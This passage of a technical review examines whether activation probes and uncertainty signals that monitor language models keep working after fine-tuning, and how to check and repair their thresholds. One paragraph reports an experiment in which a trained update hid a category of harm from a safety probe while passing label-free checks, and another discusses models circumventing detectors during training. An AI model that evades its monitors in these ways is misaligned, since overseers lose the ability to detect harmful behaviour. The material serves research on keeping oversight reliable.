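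The false positive rate rose most between Mistral-7B v0.1 and its instruction-tuned version, from 1.01 to 15.12 percent, while AUROC fell slightly, from 0.917 to 0.911. The false positive rate fell by more than half in only one test, between two instruction-tuned Mistral releases. There, detection dropped from 74 to 37 percent, but AUROC dropped only from 0.978 to 0.973. These results are very close to the second row of the table.

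Eight of the ten rises came from the first nine tests, which mostly covered updates from a base model to an instruction-tuned one and used raw-text prompts. The other nine tests mostly compared instruction-tuned models given prompts in their chat format. Shire and Kim warn that this design can't separate the effect of the kind of update from that of the input format. Token position also matters. When the probes in the second group used the last position instead of an average over the user's message, none of the false-positive rates doubled, though the layers were also selected again for that version.

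A probe's ranking of examples doesn't always survive training. Duan tested four kinds of safety probe on two models. After fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 43 percent of cases. Quantisation, which stores the weights at lower precision, caused a fall that large in at most 3 percent. The probe's target mattered even more. AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 57 percent of cases for personal information and 8 percent for refusal. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) also reports losses of roughly 8 to 10 AUROC points on Qwen2.5-3B after training on refusals.

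The choice of layer may explain part of the disagreement. Duan pooled six fixed layers, while Shire and Kim's main results use the layer where each probe worked best. Shire and Kim found AUROC losses of up to 0.106 at other layers. They leave the disagreement unexplained because the studies also used different models, data and training.

### Checking the threshold without new labels

A developer who kept the harmless prompts that set the threshold can run them through the new model. Shire and Kim summarise their scores by a mean and standard deviation, $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0$ before the update and $\mu_1$ and $\sigma_1$ after it. For a threshold $T$, they estimate how much the false-positive rate has changed as

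$$G=\frac{1-\Phi\big((T-\mu_1)/\sigma_1\big)}{1-\Phi\big((T-\mu_0)/\sigma_0\big)}$$

The check raises an alarm if $G$ is at least 2 or at most 0.5. In the worked example, $G$ is about 9 when both averages rise by 1 and 0.04 when they fall by 1.

They tried this and several alternatives on 156 combinations of update, dataset and layer from the first group. Here "damaged" means the false-positive rate had actually doubled or halved.

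| Check | Damaged cases flagged | Undamaged cases passed |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC against Duan's limits, using old labels | 1.9% | 100% |
| Estimated change in the rate, $G$ | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Counting stored prompts above the threshold | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test for any change in the scores | 96.6% | 54.3% |

Simple counting does about as well as the formula. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test detects slightly more damage but also wrongly flags nearly half of the harmless changes as damage.

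These checks on harmless prompts can't detect the case in the last row of the worked example, where only the positives move. This gap is serious after training against a detector, because the penalty is strongest on high-scoring cases. Shire and Kim demonstrated the gap with a deliberate attack. In three of five runs, their trained update hid one category of harm from the probe without triggering either the AUROC rule or the estimated-rate check. Labelled harmful prompts that the attack had not used revealed the problem in all three. A test of an uncertainty signal likewise needs some known failures as well as correct answers.

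### Repairing the reader

The simplest repair is to reset the threshold using the stored harmless prompts. In the first nine tests, this brought the average false-positive rate back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. It doesn't restore detection. For the Mistral update with 15 percent false positives, detection at the old threshold had risen from 40 to 79 percent, but only because that threshold flagged more prompts of every kind. Resetting it lowered detection to 35 percent.

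The stored examples must really be negative. When Shire and Kim replaced ten of 1,000 harmless prompts with the harmful ones that scored highest, the new threshold caught at most 1.7 percent of harmful prompts. Random labelling errors reduce detection less. In the worked example, mislabelling a random 1 percent would raise the threshold to about 2.68 and cut detection from 75 to 63 percent.

For uncertainty, a tester also has to update the stored set, because a model can lose the ability to answer questions it once answered correctly. The tester could start with factual questions that the old model answered correctly in every sample, and keep only those that the new model still answers reliably.

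Another repair maps the new activations back to the old ones, so that the frozen probe can read them. The tester runs the same unlabelled texts through both models and finds the matrix $A$ that minimises

$$\sum_x \big\lVert A\,h_{\text{new}}(x)-h_{\text{old}}(x)\big\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert A\rVert^2$$

This is a *ridge* map, which is fitted with a penalty on large entries and can stretch as well as rotate. A *Procrustes* map has no such penalty and can only rotate and reflect.

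Duan reports that label-free mapping repaired all 111 stale cases in a targeted test. The probes for personal information, for example, had lost 0.13 to 0.15 AUROC, and mapping restored them to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 originally. But a repair counted as successful if it recovered half the lost AUROC or raised the AUROC above 0.70, and neither criterion involves the threshold.

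Shire and Kim fitted both kinds of map to their two groups of updates and to nine fine-tuned models of their own. The false-positive rate was off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases with the ridge map and in 13 with the Procrustes map. The ridge penalty may be part of the reason, since it pulls mapped activations together and a 1 percent threshold depends on the extreme scores. Anyone who maps activations therefore still has to check the threshold.

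A Procrustes map would leave most spectral scores unchanged, because rotation doesn't change their eigenvalues. A ridge map could change them, but its penalty would tend to shrink weak directions, which lowers the hidden score. For these measures, setting a new threshold is probably a better first repair.

### Fresh answers and independent marking

Old answers show whether the encoding survived, but the signal also has to work on answers the new model writes. To test this, one has the new model answer a held-out set of questions and determines which answers are right without using the signal.

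How answers are marked correct can affect the test result more than the training does. *The Illusion of Progress* compared ROUGE, which counts words shared with a reference answer, with a language model acting as judge. On Mistral-7B, switching from ROUGE to the judge lowered EigenScore's average AUROC from 0.817 to 0.656 and effective rank's from 0.765 to 0.611, although the model and its uncertainty scores were unchanged. The judge's marks matched people's much more often than ROUGE's did.

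*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) explains why this happens. If the marker's errors are unrelated to the uncertainty score, they only add noise and pull AUROC towards 0.5. If both the marker and the score depend on length, the result is biased and can wrongly favour one method over another. The paper recommends a language-model judge, checked against human marks on each new task. The judge should not also be part of the uncertainty score, since the two could then make the same errors.

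The tester should also sample each question several times from both models to find out which answers training taught. The most informative questions are those that neither model can answer. Learning the answers can't explain a lower score on these questions, so a large fall suggests that the signal has drifted or that the model now repeats one wrong guess.

The share of errors a probe misses also depends on the mix of errors. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, continued partly finished solutions many times to see whether the model could still reach the right answer. In an 8-billion-parameter model, their correctness probe missed 47 percent of errors where the model could have recovered at any point they checked, but 81 percent of those where one step had ruined the solution. If a set of errors went from half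 of each kind to one-fifth recoverable, the probe would miss 74 percent instead of 64, even if its miss rate for each kind stayed the same.

### Frozen and refitted readers

A probe fitted before the training and then frozen can fail afterward even if the information remains, so the tester also fits a new probe on the trained model. Across 42 of Duan's cases, retrained probes recovered a median of 98 percent of the lost AUROC.

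Refitting the probe also shows how much signal is available. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, a probe fitted on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.908 on that model and 0.897 on its distilled successor, a drop of 0.011. A new probe fitted on the successor reached 0.930, so the old probe scored 0.033 below what was achievable there, a gap three times as large as the drop.

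The old and new probes have to be fitted by the same method. Subhnil and colleagues trained two probes on the same hidden states with different labels and training settings, and the probes ranked the two kinds of error above in opposite orders. A large angle between the old and new probes does not prove drift. Wehner and Fritz fitted ten toxicity probes to different samples of data from one unchanged model, and the average cosine between them was only 0.25.

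### Controls and repeats

To measure a penalty's effect, the tester needs a second run with the same data, reward and number of steps but no penalty. Comparing the penalized model only with the original model can't separate the penalty's effect from that of ordinary training. Wehner and Fritz's lowest detection scores, for instance, came from a run in which no probe had influenced training.

Each version needs several seeds, since run-to-run noise can be as large as the drift. Suppose AUROC varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.02. With three runs of each version, the standard error of the difference is 0.016, and the penalty's measured effect would have to exceed about 0.045 to be statistically significant at the 95 percent confidence level.

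The test needs a separate baseline that uses only features of the text, such as answer length. Subhnil and colleagues' correctness probe reached an AUROC of 0.81, but a classifier using only eleven text features, including sentence length and signs of backtracking, reached 0.77 to 0.78. The probe's advantage was smaller than the 0.05 they had required before crediting the hidden states. A signal could therefore appear to survive training because long, hesitant answers are still often wrong.

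The same record should include activation norms (the lengths of the activation vectors), because longer activations alone can raise the hidden score. If correcting for the norm restores the old false-alarm rate, the change was mostly in scale.

Results also need to be reported separately for each subject, because geometric scores vary widely between subjects. Safety probes also perform differently from one dataset to another. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* describes a threshold that caught 90 percent of unsafe prompts in one collection but only 19 to 34 percent of toxic prompts in another, on the same model. *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing* (2026) found a similar problem with a signal closer to uncertainty. Probes trained on English to predict whether a model would succeed still ranked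 problems usefully in other languages, but their probabilities were less accurate.

A test should include at least one signal that was not used in the reward, the data filtering or the choice of checkpoint. If training penalises a spectral score, a probe at a distant layer is a better held-out signal than another spectral score. The test should also check correctness directly.

Finally, the tests should run at several points in training and continue after the behaviour seems stable, because one test at the end could miss ordinary drift or circumvention. Drift can peak early, as when Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral-7B on safety data and the false-positive rate at the worst layer was 21 times its target after 25 steps and 10 times after 100. Circumvention can come later. In one experiment, a small network needed several hundred steps to develop a nonlinear code.

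### Survival, recoverable drift or loss

The verdict depends on how much of the original reader still works.

| Verdict | Result | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | The frozen reader keeps its ranking, false-alarm rate and detection rate within the agreed margins, on old texts and fresh answers, and still beats the text baseline | Continued use of the same reader and threshold, until the next round of training |
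| Recoverable drift, threshold only | The frozen ranking holds, but the false-alarm or detection rate doesn't | Use after setting a new threshold on freshly checked answers |
| Recoverable drift, direction or layer | The frozen ranking fails, but a refitted reader does about as well as one fitted to the control run | Checks before release with the refitted reader, but no reliance on the old one as an alarm during training |
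| Loss | No frozen or refitted reader beats the text baseline, although the model still lacks many answers | No further use as an uncertainty signal; checks on answers have to replace it |

A signal can survive even if its average score falls, provided the model has learned more answers and its remaining errors still score high. In the worked example, a fall of 1 in both averages counts as threshold drift, and moving the threshold to 1.33 restores the false alarm rate of 1 percent and the detection rate of 75 percent. If only the positives' average falls, no threshold can restore both rates, and whether the signal has survived depends on how well a refitted reader performs.

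Loss of the signal is the hardest outcome to establish, because a nonlinear probe or a probe on another layer might still recover it. In practice, "lost" means that none of the methods tried can find the signal. That is enough reason to stop relying on it, but it doesn't show that the model has stopped representing its own uncertainty.
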